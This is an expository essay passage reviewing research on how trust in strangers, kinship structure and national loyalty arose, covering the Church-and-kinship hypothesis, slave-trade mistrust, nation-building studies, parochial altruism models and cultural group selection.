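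In 2019 the economist Morgan Kelly reanalysed published studies of this kind and replaced their historical variables with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map. The random numbers often fitted the modern outcomes better than the original variables did.

Schulz and colleagues anticipated the problem and recalculated their national results with standard errors that allow for distance and for shared genetic or cultural history. They report that the relationships generally held. This kind of correction changes the uncertainty of an estimate but not the estimate itself. If Spain and Portugal have similar families because both inherited them from the same older culture, the analysis may still attribute that similarity to the Church.

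The estimate also depends on whether the analysis accounts for shared cultural ancestry. Passmore and Watts matched 148 countries to a family tree of languages, which served as a rough record of that ancestry. Without the tree, each century under the Western Church was associated with a fall of 0.23 standard deviations in kinship intensity. With it, the fall was about three-quarters smaller, at 0.06 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.10).

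This seriously weakens the estimate, though the reanalysis may overcorrect. The Church and the languages of Western Europe spread through some of the same conquests and settlements, so controlling for how languages are related may remove part of a real effect of the Church. The language tree was also coarse, because it was based on words for only 40 concepts and included only the most widely spoken language of each country. Passmore and Watts say further models are warranted. They reanalysed the link between the Church and kinship but did not test the link between kinship and trust.

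### Did the Church change families?

The Church's decrees show what bishops wanted, but they are a poor guide to whom people married. If every couple had two children who married, and nobody married a relative, each person would have 4 first cousins and 4,096 sixth cousins, too many for villagers to know or priests to check. In 1215 the Church reduced the ban from sixth cousins to third cousins, saying that people couldn't keep to the wider ban without serious hardship. It also granted exceptions, and Schulz and colleagues' figures for cousin marriage in twentieth-century Italy, Spain and France come from requests for the Pope's permission. The ban could still have had a large effect, since a ban on first cousins alone, if people mostly obeyed it, would have prevented the marriages that tie families most closely.

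Passmore and Watts suggest that the Church's decrees may instead have followed changes already under way in European families, or that the two reinforced each other. Monogamy was probably common in Europe from the Neolithic, thousands of years before the Church existed. Little evidence survives about cousin marriage before the Church, and most of it concerns rich Romans.

Schulz and colleagues' measure of exposure makes this harder to settle. According to Passmore and Watts, it counts a country's years only from when the country had a Christian ruler who had adopted the marriage rules. Rulers may have adopted these rules more readily where families were already small and independent.

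Markets are another possible cause. In recent times, people who can earn wages and move for work have tended to rely less on relatives. Henrich argues that Europe was different because its clans broke down before impersonal markets arose. If he is right, the order of events makes the Church a more likely cause than markets, but it doesn't rule out other changes that came before both.

Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no decisive natural experiment. They checked whether Roman roads, medieval universities, monasteries or population density in the year 500 could explain the regional results, and found that the link with the Church mostly remained. This makes several rival explanations less likely, but it can't show what a typical peasant family looked like before the Church arrived.

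### Kinship without the Church

The economist Benjamin Enke studied the later steps of the argument without starting from the Church. In his model in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019), parents can teach their children universal moral values, which make them cooperate even with strangers, but the teaching takes effort. Where families are large and close, people already have many relatives to cooperate with, so parents gain less from teaching these values. As technology makes trade with strangers more profitable, societies with loose kinship benefit first, because parents there have been teaching universal values for generations.

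Enke measured how tight kinship was in 1,311 pre-industrial ethnic groups by looking at extended families, couples living with parents, lineages and localised clans. He linked these groups to surveys of people living today. People whose ancestors had looser kinship ties have a smaller gap between trust in their own group and trust in outsiders. They put more weight on universal moral values than on loyalty to their community. They also report stronger guilt relative to shame, and are more willing to punish wrongs against others relative to avenging wrongs against themselves. Enke found the same pattern in comparisons within countries.

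This supports the link between kinship and impartiality, but it isn't fully independent of Schulz and colleagues' evidence, because both studies use the same ethnographic database for kinship and the World Values Survey for trust in outsiders. Enke also suggests a different origin for tight kinship. Kinship was tighter in places suited to malaria and to the tsetse fly, which spreads sleeping sickness, perhaps because disease made travel dangerous. Disease might then have directly made people wary of strangers, as the research on parasites suggests, and separately tightened kinship. But Schulz and colleagues report that their national findings generally hold after allowing for parasites and tropical regions.

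In Enke's data, kinship tightness had almost no relation to population density, a rough measure of pre-industrial development, until the Industrial Revolution, when places with tight kinship began to fall behind. This is evidence against the idea that prosperity came first and loosened families.

### The slave trade and mistrust

History can also reduce trust. In 2011 the economists Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon compared present-day survey answers in sub-Saharan Africa with records of the Atlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades. Raiders seized many of the people shipped abroad, but neighbours, friends and even relatives tricked or sold others. Nunn and Wantchekon found that people from ethnic groups that had lost more members to the trade had less trust in outsiders and in their own relatives and neighbours. Tight kinship produces a different pattern, in which people distrust outsiders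 but rely on their families.

Slavers might have taken more people from groups whose members already distrusted and betrayed one another. To deal with this, Nunn and Wantchekon used the distance from each group's historical homeland to the coast, since groups near the coast generally lost more people. Distance from the sea could affect trust in other ways, such as through ordinary trade, but they found no similar link between distance and trust outside Africa. They also separated the effect of people's ancestry from the effect of where they now live. Ancestry mattered more, so bad local government is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kelly's warning still applies, because neighboring ethnic groups share much besides their losses to slavers.

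Nunn (2020), in *History as Evolution*, presents a model that helps to explain how such mistrust could last. In each generation, some people pay a cost *κ* to work out which of two actions suits present conditions. The others are traditionalists, who save the cost by copying someone from the previous generation. The right action gains *β* and the wrong one loses *β*. Δ is the chance in each generation of an upheaval that may change which action is right. When *κ* is greater than Δ*β*, the share of traditionalists settles at

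*x* = (*κ* − Δ*β*) / (*κ*(1 − Δ))

Suppose the two actions are trusting and distrusting strangers. If *β* is 10, *κ* is 4 and Δ is 0.1, then *x* is 3/3.6, so five people in six are traditionalists. Suppose also that everyone learned distrust during a slave trade, but the trade has ended and trusting is now the better choice. The sixth of the population who check for themselves which action is better switch at once. Traditionalists switch only when they copy someone who trusts. If the share of traditionalists stays the same, 48% of people will still distrust strangers in the fourth generation, about a century later.

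### Learned expectations and learned values

The evidence that culture is a major source of differences in impersonal trust is stronger than the evidence for any single account of how those differences began. Fairness towards strangers varies with markets, and trust varies with family structure even within countries. The slave trade suggests that people can learn distrust from events and pass it down. The differences that persist among migrants' children are also evidence for culture. The evidence that the medieval Church started the change in Europe is much weaker, because so much of it comes from a few clusters of related countries.

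Genes may contribute, although the heritability of trust within a population can't show why populations differ. Schulz and colleagues argue that the Church's policies are recent enough, and their effects local enough, to suggest a central role for cultural transmission. The timing alone doesn't rule out selection, which at the earlier illustrative rate could shift average trust by 1.6 standard deviations in a thousand years, far more than the 0.12 they found between European regions. But selection would have had to follow the spread of bishoprics across Europe, and nobody has shown that it did. Schulz and colleagues also allow that each generation may adjust afresh to small families, but this can't fully explain differences that have outlasted the old family systems.

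Even a purely cultural cause of distrust could leave people's values unchanged. Nunn defines culture to include both values and beliefs, but in his model everyone seeks the same payoffs. A traditionalist who distrusts strangers a century after the slave trade ended wants the same things as her trusting neighbour. She has inherited an outdated expectation about other people, which leads her to follow a strategy that no longer works.

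The usual trust question measures only what people expect of others, but some of the other measures come closer to what they want. In the dictator game, the other player can't reward or punish anyone, so expectations about his behaviour give a selfish player no reason to share. In the other two games, the link between offers and markets was no weaker after accounting for how readily each population punished low offers, so fear of punishment is unlikely to explain it. Enke's findings on guilt also suggest that people in loose-kinship societies have internalised some norms. But Henrich and colleagues say the fairness they measured includes whatever mix of motives and expectations leads people to divide money more equally. A woman who gives half her stake to a stranger may care about him or about fairness, or she may be following the local custom for dealing with strangers.

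## Nationalism as a learned loyalty

Players in the fairness games shared money with strangers they knew nothing about. If they had known the strangers' nationality, a person who cared equally about everyone would have ignored it, while a nationalist would have given more to a compatriot. Goetz's commenter called this loyalty to millions of compatriots, but not to foreigners, a good strategy for conquering the world.

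The formula for social discounting can't describe a nationalist, however low we set *k*. Suppose he lives in a country of 10 million people and ranks everyone in the world by closeness, with compatriots first. For the last compatriot to count half as much as the person closest to him, *k* would have to be about one in 10 million. But his sister would then count hardly more than a man across town, and the first foreigner on the list would count almost exactly as much as the last compatriot. Lowering *k* brings him nearer to impartial concern for everyone, but to become a nationalist he also has to draw a line between compatriots and foreigners.

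### Schools, newspapers and kin

Ernest Gellner, Benedict Anderson and Eugen Weber all thought people learned to draw this line fairly recently. In *Nations and Nationalism* (1983), Gellner argued that a farming village could manage with its own dialect because villagers worked beside people they had known all their lives. Factories and offices need workers who can read instructions, change jobs and deal with strangers, so they need a common written language. Only a state can run enough schools to teach it to everyone. People whose prospects depend on that language then want a state that uses it.

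In *Imagined Communities* (1983), Anderson emphasized the role of printing in the rise of nationalism. Once printers had sold what they could to the few people who read Latin, they turned to everyday languages, and readers of French or German began to think of themselves as a public. A man reading his morning newspaper knew that thousands of people he would never meet were reading the same news.

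According to an official survey of 1863, about a quarter of the population in France lived in non-French-speaking communes. In *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976), Weber argued that roads, railways, village schools and military service made most peasants French between 1870 and 1914. When war came in 1914, far fewer men resisted the call-up than the government had feared.

Gellner's theory doesn't easily explain why the Greeks, who had hardly any industry, rose against the Ottoman Empire in 1821. Anderson and Weber are better at explaining how people learned that they belonged to a nation than why anyone would die for it.

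In *The Ethnic Phenomenon* (1981), Pierre van den Berghe treated ethnic loyalty as an extension of the tendency to favour relatives. People mostly married within small groups, so those who shared a language and customs were usually distant relatives. Azar Gat developed a related view in *Nations* (2013), arguing that Egyptians, Koreans and Japanese had states built around a shared culture and a belief in common descent many centuries before factories or newspapers existed.

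Compatriots are too distantly related for Hamilton's rule to explain much by itself. Suppose *r* between two compatriots, measured against foreigners, is 0.01. Selection would favour a man giving up the chance of two children to help one compatriot only if his help let that compatriot have more than 200 extra children. A soldier helps many people at once, but his contribution to each is tiny. Van den Berghe's theory is more plausible as a psychological claim that people respond to signs of kinship, such as a familiar accent, and that politicians imitate those signs when they talk about the motherland and her sons.

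Voorhees, Read and Gabora (2018), in *Identity, Kinship, and the Evolution of Cooperation*, doubt that human kinship systems were ever based on biological relatedness. They argue that a newborn becomes a person with a social identity when her community gives her a place in its kinship system, and that people cooperate with those their culture counts as kin. If they are right, a politician who calls citizens brothers is adding people to a category that culture had always defined, rather than tricking an instinct for detecting blood relatives.

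Gellner's and van den Berghe's theories can both be partly true. Schools and newspapers could determine whom people count as members of their group, while an inherited readiness to favour one's own group could explain why they learn to make this distinction so easily.

### A readiness to take sides

The best-known evidence for such a readiness comes from experiments with groups that have no history or purpose. In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues reported on schoolboys in Bristol, aged 14 and 15. The researchers told the boys they were grouped by how they estimated numbers of dots, or by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but actually assigned them at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group, and could give nothing to himself.

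Most boys favoured their own group. In one task, they chose how many points to give a member of their own group and an outsider. The options ranged from 7 points for the member and 1 for the outsider to 19 for the member and 25 for the outsider. Many boys gave up some of their own group's points to keep it ahead of the other group.

In 2011 Yarrow Dunham, Andrew Baron and Susan Carey found something similar in five-year-olds. Children who were given T-shirts in randomly assigned colours preferred other children wearing the same colour. Five-year-olds have already seen plenty of teams, so this doesn't prove that the tendency is inborn, but it does show that a shared shirt colour is enough to bring it out.

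Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues suspected that participants in these experiments expected something in return. Each boy in Bristol knew that the others were dividing money too, and he may have hoped that members of his group would favour him. When the researchers fixed a participant's own payment in advance, so that nobody could repay him, the favouritism disappeared. On this reading, the boys favoured fellow admirers of Klee as a strategy to get favours in return, not because they cared about them.

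People who favour their own side don't necessarily want to hurt the other. In 2008 Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv gave players two ways to help their group, one of which also took money from a rival group. Most players who helped chose the way that harmed nobody.

### Altruism and war

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) proposes how hostility to outsiders could have evolved together with generosity to insiders. In the paper's simulation, foragers can inherit altruism, parochialism, both or neither. Altruists help their group even when doing so harms them, and parochials are hostile to other groups. Only people with both traits fight, because the others are friendly to outsiders or unwilling to risk their lives.

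Within a group, altruism and parochialism are both handicaps. An altruist gives up 0.01 units of fitness to create a benefit of 0.02, but she shares it with 25 others and gets back less than 0.001. Parochials miss out on the gains from peaceful dealings with neighbouring groups. Without war, tolerant people who help nobody would leave the most children.

War can reverse this. Suppose that 60% of one group are fighters and 30% are tolerant, while 40% of its neighbours are fighters and 50% are tolerant. The chance that a meeting stays friendly is the product of the two tolerant shares, 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, so 85% of meetings turn hostile. The chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war is the gap between the two shares of fighters, here 20%, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. In a war, 14% of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger side wins, half of the losing group's survivors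 also die, and the winners' children take their places.

The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were fighters and a quarter of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds were fighters and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The change from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Even in the warlike state, a fighter would have left more children by staying at home, because his risk of death outweighed his share of any victory. His trait spread because groups with many fighters usually beat groups with few, so the benefits of his sacrifice went largely to other fighters.

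The result depends on group size and how much people move between groups. Choi and Bowles assume groups of about 78 people of all ages, and let a quarter of each generation move to another group at random. With larger groups or more migration, groups become more alike, and both war and fighters become rarer.

Migrants in the simulation also keep no ties to the group they left, though real foragers do. In 2011 Kim Hill and colleagues examined 32 foraging societies and found that most people who lived together were not close relatives, and that both brothers and sisters often moved away. A man whose sister lives in the next band has a reason to keep the peace with it. This objection is somewhat weaker because a group in Choi and Bowles's simulation could represent an alliance of three bands, which might include many of those relatives.

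Researchers also dispute how common war was. In the warlike state of the simulation, 3.6% of the population dies in war each generation, and Choi and Bowles cite archaeological and ethnographic estimates more than three times as high. In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg challenged the idea that war was this common. They collected 148 killings from accounts of 21 mobile foraging societies and found that a lone killer committed more than half. Nearly two-thirds resulted from accidents, quarrels between families or individuals, or executions within the group. But states had already influenced many of these societies by the time anyone described them, so they may have been more peaceful than foragers 20,000 years ago.

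Choi and Bowles say that nobody has found genes for the two traits, and that they have only shown how such genes could have spread if they existed. The behaviour itself has been observed. In an experiment they cite from Papua New Guinea, onlookers gave more to members of their own language group, and punished outsiders more heavily for being ungenerous to one of its members. But people could have learned to do this. Choi and Bowles also say that teaching can easily redirect or override hostility to outsiders, and that anyone who wants to apply the model to people today must first add cultural learning to it.

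### Teaching people to belong

If loyalty to a nation is learned, governments should be able to teach it. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied new politics textbooks that China introduced in high schools between 2004 and 2010. Provinces switched in different years, and students in the same province who started high school one year apart could have used different books. The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared neighbouring year groups. They used provinces that did not switch in those years to account for other changes over time.

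Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought China was more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These views moved by 10–20% of a standard deviation, enough to raise support for an opinion from 50% to between 54% and 58%. The differences did not fade among older students, some of whom had left school several years earlier.

The government also wanted the books to strengthen a national identity that included ethnic minorities. Students moved slightly in that direction, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They were not significantly more likely to have worked with minority students, and they did not trust people in general any more than before. This is only weak evidence against Gellner and Weber, because both sets of textbooks came from the same government and everyone surveyed had spent years in Chinese schools, whereas Weber wrote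 about villagers whose grandparents had hardly been to school.

In 2013, Irma Clots-Figueras and Paolo Masella studied a larger change, the switch to teaching in Catalan in Catalonia's schools. People who had been taught in Catalan for more years felt more Catalan, even if their parents had no Catalan origins. Cantoni and colleagues object that the language and the content of lessons changed together, at a time of wider political change.

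Compulsion can also backfire. Vasiliki Fouka examined American states that banned German from schools after the First World War. German-Americans who had grown up under the bans were less likely to volunteer for the army in the Second World War and more likely to marry within their own ethnic group.

Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante (2019), in *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences*, matched 69 official football games, played between 2002 and 2015, with interviews of more than 37,000 people in 25 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Interviewers happened to reach some people in the 15 days before their national team played and others in the 15 days after. Respondents said whether they felt more attached to their nation or to their ethnic group.

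*Correction to "Building Nations through Shared Experiences"* (Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante, 2024) fixed errors in the published figures. In the corrected data, a victory reduced the share of people who put their ethnic group first by 4.2 percentage points, from about 14% to 10%. The share who trusted other ethnic groups rose by 14 points, or 30%. Victories in friendly matches made no clear difference, while victories over traditional rivals had a larger effect. Victories also stood out less from draws and defeats after the correction, so winning may matter less than the original results suggested.

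This effect had not faded when Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues extended the period to 30 days on either side of a match, but they could not follow it further. Miguel's 2004 comparison of neighbouring districts in Kenya and Tanzania suggests that governments can produce a more lasting effect. Tanzania had spent decades promoting Swahili and a national curriculum, and its ethnically mixed villages cooperated better on schools and wells than mixed villages in Kenya did. But the study compared only two districts, so other differences between the countries could explain the result.

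After football victories, the share of people who would dislike having immigrants or foreign workers as neighbours rose by 1.9 points. That is too small to distinguish from no change, but the data are also compatible with a rise of about 5 points. Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Andrew Bertoli, who found that international football makes conflict between states more likely. Loyalty limited to one's own country could bring ethnic groups together while setting countries against each other.

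The evidence that football reduces violence within a country is weaker. In *Building Nations through Shared Experiences*, Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues compared countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations with countries that narrowly failed, and reported 9% fewer violent incidents over the next six months. A replication by Delpeyrou and Bertoli (2024) counted 41 errors in the 109 cases and found much weaker evidence of a reduction. Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante (2024) replied that most of these were differences of judgement. Their correction removed six cases and added six others, and the estimate fell to 8%, only about two standard errors from zero.

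In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda murdered more than 70% of the country's Tutsi minority. The new government later used radio to persuade people to think of themselves as Rwandans instead of as Hutu or Tutsi. Because mountains block radio signals in some parts of the country, Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, could compare people who had been exposed to the broadcasts with people who hadn't. In experiments, those who had been exposed paid less attention to ethnicity, trusted the other group more and were more willing to meet its members face to face.

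Blouin and Mukand acknowledge, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Is Kagame succeeding at nation-building?*, that it is hard to tell real reconciliation from show in a country whose government controls the media. They think their experiments captured a real change. But they compared people in different places instead of following the same people over time, so they can't show how long the change would last if the broadcasts stopped.

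### Why people die for a nation

Nationalism could be a strategy, a changed parameter or a new value. If it is a strategy, a person is loyal because his country protects him and his family. If a parameter has changed, he cares about people as he always did, but now counts compatriots as his own people. If he has acquired a new value, the nation matters to him for its own sake, not only for the sake of the people in it.

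A self-interested strategy can explain why people pay taxes and cheer at parades, but it less easily explains why they volunteer to fight. Suppose a country of 40 million people is at war, victory would give each of them ten extra years of life, and one more soldier raises the chance of victory by one in a million. Enlisting would add about five minutes to a man's own expected lifespan through the greater chance of victory, but a 5% risk of losing 40 years would shorten it by two years. The government can change his mind by shooting deserters, and his neighbours can do so by calling him a coward. Without such pressure, a man who cared only about himself would stay at home, and caring about his family too would hardly change his decision.

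A changed parameter can explain the volunteer well. His enlistment also gives 40 million compatriots an expected five minutes each, which adds up to 400 years. If he gives each of them just 1/200 of the weight he gives himself, those years are worth two of his own, enough to balance the risk. So he need not love his compatriots as much as his cousins, but he must care less about the enemy. If 40 million people on the other side would lose as much by defeat, and he gave them the same weight as his compatriots, the benefits and harms to other people would cancel out. Impartial concern would then give him no reason to fight, although it might if one side were defending itself against massacre.

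The football results also seem to reflect a changed setting more than a new value. Few people could develop a lasting love of country in two weeks, but a victory could easily remind them of a group they already belonged to. Respondents had to compare their nation with their ethnic group in the survey question, so their answers could change even if they cared about both as much as before. The rise in trust may reflect only new expectations of other ethnic groups, just as the students in Cantoni and colleagues' study may only have changed their beliefs about officials.

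Concern for compatriots can't explain everyone who dies for a country. Some soldiers fight on when the war is plainly lost and their deaths will help nobody. And if a richer neighbour offered to annex a country, and everyone in it would be safer and better off, a man who cared only about his compatriots' safety and comfort would accept. If he would rather die than see his country disappear, he seems to value the nation itself, though he may still be thinking of his compatriots if most of them want independence too.

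Voorhees and colleagues argue that membership of a group becomes part of a person's identity, and that a threat to the group can then produce the same bodily reactions as a threat to the person's own life. A man who feels an insult to the flag as an attack on himself doesn't need to calculate what his compatriots will gain. This would explain sacrifices that benefit nobody, but they offer it as a theory and do not measure it in soldiers.

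Studies of soldiers also suggest that many may die for people they know. In 1948 the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz concluded from interviews with German prisoners that most had kept fighting out of loyalty to their comrades, and that Nazi ideology mattered much less. In 2011 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues questioned 179 members of Libyan rebel battalions. Nearly half of the front-line fighters felt a stronger bond with their battalion than with their own families. This kind of loyalty doesn't require a nation, since a forager could have felt it for the men he hunted with.

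The historian Omer Bartov objected that German units on the Eastern Front lost men too quickly for friendships to hold them together, yet the soldiers fought on. He credited ideology, along with discipline so harsh that the army executed thousands of its own men. Comradeship also can't explain why a man enlists, since he has no comrades yet. His reasons may change once he does. A peasant's son called up in 1914 could have gone to avoid arrest and then learned to love France in the trenches.

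## Which values spread, and whether they are adaptive

A state that can call up a million men willing to die for France has an advantage over a neighbour whose villagers will fight only for their own valley. The commenter who answered Goetz made the broader claim that trust and loyalty towards strangers are a good strategy for conquest. Charles Darwin had similarly suggested in 1871 that a tribe with many loyal, brave and sympathetic members would defeat most other tribes. Researchers who defend the idea today mostly apply it to culture instead of genes.

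### Selection within and between groups

In cultural group selection, a norm becomes more common because the groups that follow it do well. A group may conquer its neighbours and impose its norms on them. It may have more surviving children, who learn its norms at home. It may attract migrants who adopt the local customs, or its neighbours may copy it because it is rich or powerful.

But a norm that helps a group can hurt the people who follow it. Suppose two villages have 100 adults each. In the first, 80 people help anyone in need, and in the second only 20 do. Everyone in a village benefits from the help, including those who never give any. Helpers in the first village raise 1.3 children each and the others raise 1.4. In the second village, helpers raise 1.0 and the others raise 1.1. If all children copy their parents, the helpers' share falls in both villages, from 80% to 79% in the first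 and from 20% to 18.5% in the second. But their share of the combined population rises from 50% to nearly 52%, because the first village raises 132 children and the second raises 108.

The biologist George Price devised an equation that separates these two effects, and *Cultural group selection for group-enthusiast physicists* applies it to culture. In a simple version, a trait spreads when

*FB* > (1 − *F*)*C*

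Here *F* is the share of the variation between people that lies between groups and not within them. *B* is how much better the average person does in a group where everyone has the trait than in a group where nobody has it. *C* is how much worse a person with the trait does than a neighbour without it. Rearranging gives a threshold:

*B*/*C* > (1 − *F*)/*F*

In the two villages, *F* is 0.36, so the threshold is about 1.8. *B* is 0.4 children and *C* is 0.1. Their ratio, *B*/*C*, is 4, which is above the threshold, so the helpers become more common.

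Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, estimated *F* for neighbouring countries, since neighbours are the most likely to compete. *F* averaged about 0.08 for answers to the World Values Survey and about 0.005 for genes. The thresholds are therefore 11.5 for culture (0.92/0.08) and 199 for genes (0.995/0.005). Suppose a trait leaves people 1% worse off than others in their group who lack it. Selection between groups would favour the trait only if it made the average member of the group at least 11.5% better off if it is learned, or 199% better off (about three times as well off as before) if it is genetic.

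The threshold measures how much a group must gain for each unit its members sacrifice. It doesn't show that trusting strangers brings a gain of that size, or that countries replace one another often enough for the gain to matter. A ratio of 11.5 is also still hard to meet. Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis* quotes Bell and colleagues saying they have good reasons to think their cultural figure is too low, which would make the true threshold easier to meet.

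Ross and Atkinson (2016), in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure*, raise the opposite problem, that a high *F* can come from gradual change across a map, with no real boundary between groups. Suppose the share of people who trust strangers rises along a row of ten villages, from 5% in the first to 95% in the last, in steps of 10 points. If a researcher draws a line down the middle, the two halves average 25% and 75%, which gives an *F* of 0.25 and a threshold of only 3. But the two villages on either side of the line, which are the most likely to fight over a field, stand at 45% and 55%, which gives an *F* of 0.01 and a threshold of 99.

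In another 2016 commentary, critics doubted that a cultural *F* measures the same thing as a genetic one. What a person means by agreeing that "most people can be trusted" depends on her language and whom she has in mind, whereas a gene variant is the same wherever its carrier lives.

The threshold matters much less if following the norm leaves people no worse off than their neighbours. If a village fines anyone who refuses to help, and the fine is a bigger burden than helping, then the selfish choice is to help. *Transmission coupling mechanisms* (Boyd and Richerson, 2010) discusses competition between groups that have settled on different norms of this kind. Selection within each group keeps its norm in place, so competition between groups doesn't have to overcome selection within them. This is probably the more plausible form of the theory, though it means that people may be helping each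 other only to avoid the fine.

### How often groups replace one another

Even a very useful norm spreads slowly if groups rarely disappear. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected ethnographers' records of clans in New Guinea to find out how often clans disappeared. Between 1.6% and 31.3% did so in each 25-year generation, depending on the people studied, according to *The New Guinea Puzzle* by Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history. The median was 16.7%, and the rate among the Mae Enga was 18%. Typically, a clan disappeared when it lost a war and most of its members scattered to join other clans where they had relatives.

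At the median rate, a clan lasts six generations on average, or 150 years, but a norm would take much longer to spread. Suppose 10% of clans have a norm that cuts their risk of disappearing from 16.7% to 8% per generation, and that the surviving clans split to fill the empty land. The norm would need about 22 generations, or 550 years, to reach half the clans. Soltis and colleagues similarly estimated that one group-beneficial trait would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. The destruction of groups is therefore far too slow to explain changes within a few generations, such as the one Weber described in France.

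Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, point out that the fate of refugees rules out genetic selection between clans but leaves cultural selection possible. Survivors carry their genes into the winning clans, so genetic differences between clans soon vanish. But if refugees have to follow the rules of the clan that takes them in, its norms can survive their arrival. Richerson and colleagues also admit that the New Guinea records contain little information about which norms the wars favoured. Turchin's puzzle is that New Guinea clans often disappeared but whole cultures rarely did. When one Mae Enga clan destroyed another, the land still belonged to people with Mae Enga customs.

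Richerson and colleagues think the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, make a better example. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly traced the difference between them to bridewealth, the cattle a groom's family pays to the bride's. Nuer customs held together larger tribes, so the Nuer could bring more men to a fight. They expanded rapidly into Dinka territory in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and absorbed many of the people they defeated. Wider loyalty does seem to have won wars here, but it came from a network of marriages and cattle debts, which is nearly the opposite of trusting people without any tie to them.

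In 2013 Turchin, Thomas Currie and colleagues modelled the same process on the scale of empires. They divided Africa and Eurasia into squares about 100 kilometres wide and simulated the period from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Each square of farmland began as a small independent state. States attacked their neighbours, and larger states with more institutions for cooperating usually won. The winner annexed the loser's land and sometimes imposed its own institutions there. These institutions were a burden to maintain, so states lost them much more easily than they gained them. Cavalry and other military techniques spread outwards from the nomads of the steppe and made defeat more likely to wipe out the loser's institutions.

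Large states appeared in the simulation in roughly the same places and centuries as in the historical record, and the model accounted for about 65% of the variation in the historical data. This is good evidence that intense warfare helped to produce large states. It is much weaker evidence about trust, because Turchin and colleagues compared their simulation with maps of empires, not with records of how people treated strangers. An empire can hold a large territory with tax collectors and garrisons even if its peasants trust no one outside their own villages.

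Copying can be much faster than conquest because nobody has to die or move. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay on the economist Robin Hanson, suggests that by 1870 every nation had noticed Britain's success and begun to imitate it, which is why people all over the world wear suits and play football. But imitators who can't tell why Britain was rich will copy customs that didn't contribute to its wealth, such as keeping lawns, along with institutions that did, such as banks. People also copy successful individuals. When Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues let players in cooperation experiments see who had earned the most, the players tended to imitate the high earners, who were usually the most selfish people in the group, so cooperation fell.

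Another objection is that cooperation may vary for reasons that have little to do with inherited norms. In a study published in 2011, Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace ran a cooperation game in 16 villages of the Pahari Korwa, a forager-horticulturalist people in India. Cooperation varied about as much between these villages as it had between whole societies in earlier research, and some of the variation was associated with features such as village size. If cooperation can vary that much within one people who share a culture, a difference between two peoples isn't enough to show that they learned different norms.

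### Did trust conquer the world?

The commenter's main evidence was that individualistic nations had defeated collectivist tribes. That description fits some colonial wars but not the most dramatic ones. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs ruled an empire of millions. He had a few hundred Spaniards, and later tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated the Aztecs. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population before the final siege. Cortés also lived centuries before most Europeans felt much loyalty to a nation, so if Alexander is excluded for predating nationalism, Cortés should be too.

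Historians and economists have several explanations for European conquest that don't assume Europeans had better values. Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia had more plants and animals suited to farming, and that crops spread easily along its east-west axis because the climate changes little in that direction. Farming supported dense populations, which developed metal tools, states and resistance to epidemic diseases. This explains why Eurasians conquered the Americas and not the reverse, but not why the conquerors were western Europeans rather than the Chinese.

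Philip Hoffman's narrower answer, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), was that European rulers fought each other almost constantly for centuries and spent heavily on gunpowder weapons, which kept improving as a result. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson emphasised institutions instead, arguing in 2005 that Atlantic trade enriched merchants in countries such as England and the Netherlands, where kings were already relatively weak. The merchants then used their wealth to demand secure property rights.

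Trust might still have contributed to some of these advantages. A merchant who buys a share in a voyage relies on a captain he may never meet, and the British state paid for its navy by borrowing from thousands of strangers. But the merchant may invest because he thinks captains are honest or because he can sue one who isn't, and good courts could have produced the trust. The correlation between trust and national wealth is ambiguous for the same reason.

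Enke found that societies with tight kinship fell behind only from the Industrial Revolution, which suggests that wider trust may be a good strategy under certain conditions rather than a general recipe for conquest. Dealing fairly with strangers may help a society once there are factories, railways and distant customers, but harm it where most strangers are raiders. Japan industrialised quickly and defeated Russia in 1905 with intense national loyalty but without a reputation for individualism. National loyalty, at least, doesn't seem to need the individualism that the commenter attached to it.

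There is good evidence that large, well-organised groups have often displaced smaller ones, but much weaker evidence that they won because their members trusted strangers. None of this evidence bears on impartial concern for everyone, because conquest requires cooperation only within the conquering group.

### Hanson's case that selection has stopped working

Hanson accepts that competition between cultures produced much of what people now value about civilisation, but he fears that this competition has nearly stopped. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his argument at length, and *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* sets out a version he gave in a 2024 talk.

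In Hanson's account, technology and business methods still improve quickly because a person or firm can change them alone. A factory can try a new machine, and if it works, other factories will buy it. Nobody can try out a new marriage custom alone, because the custom consists of what a whole community expects. The only thorough test of such a norm is whether communities that follow it do better over generations than those that don't. Hanson compares this to biology, where some features vary easily within a species and others define the species itself. Evolution tests the defining features mainly through some species flourishing and others dying out.

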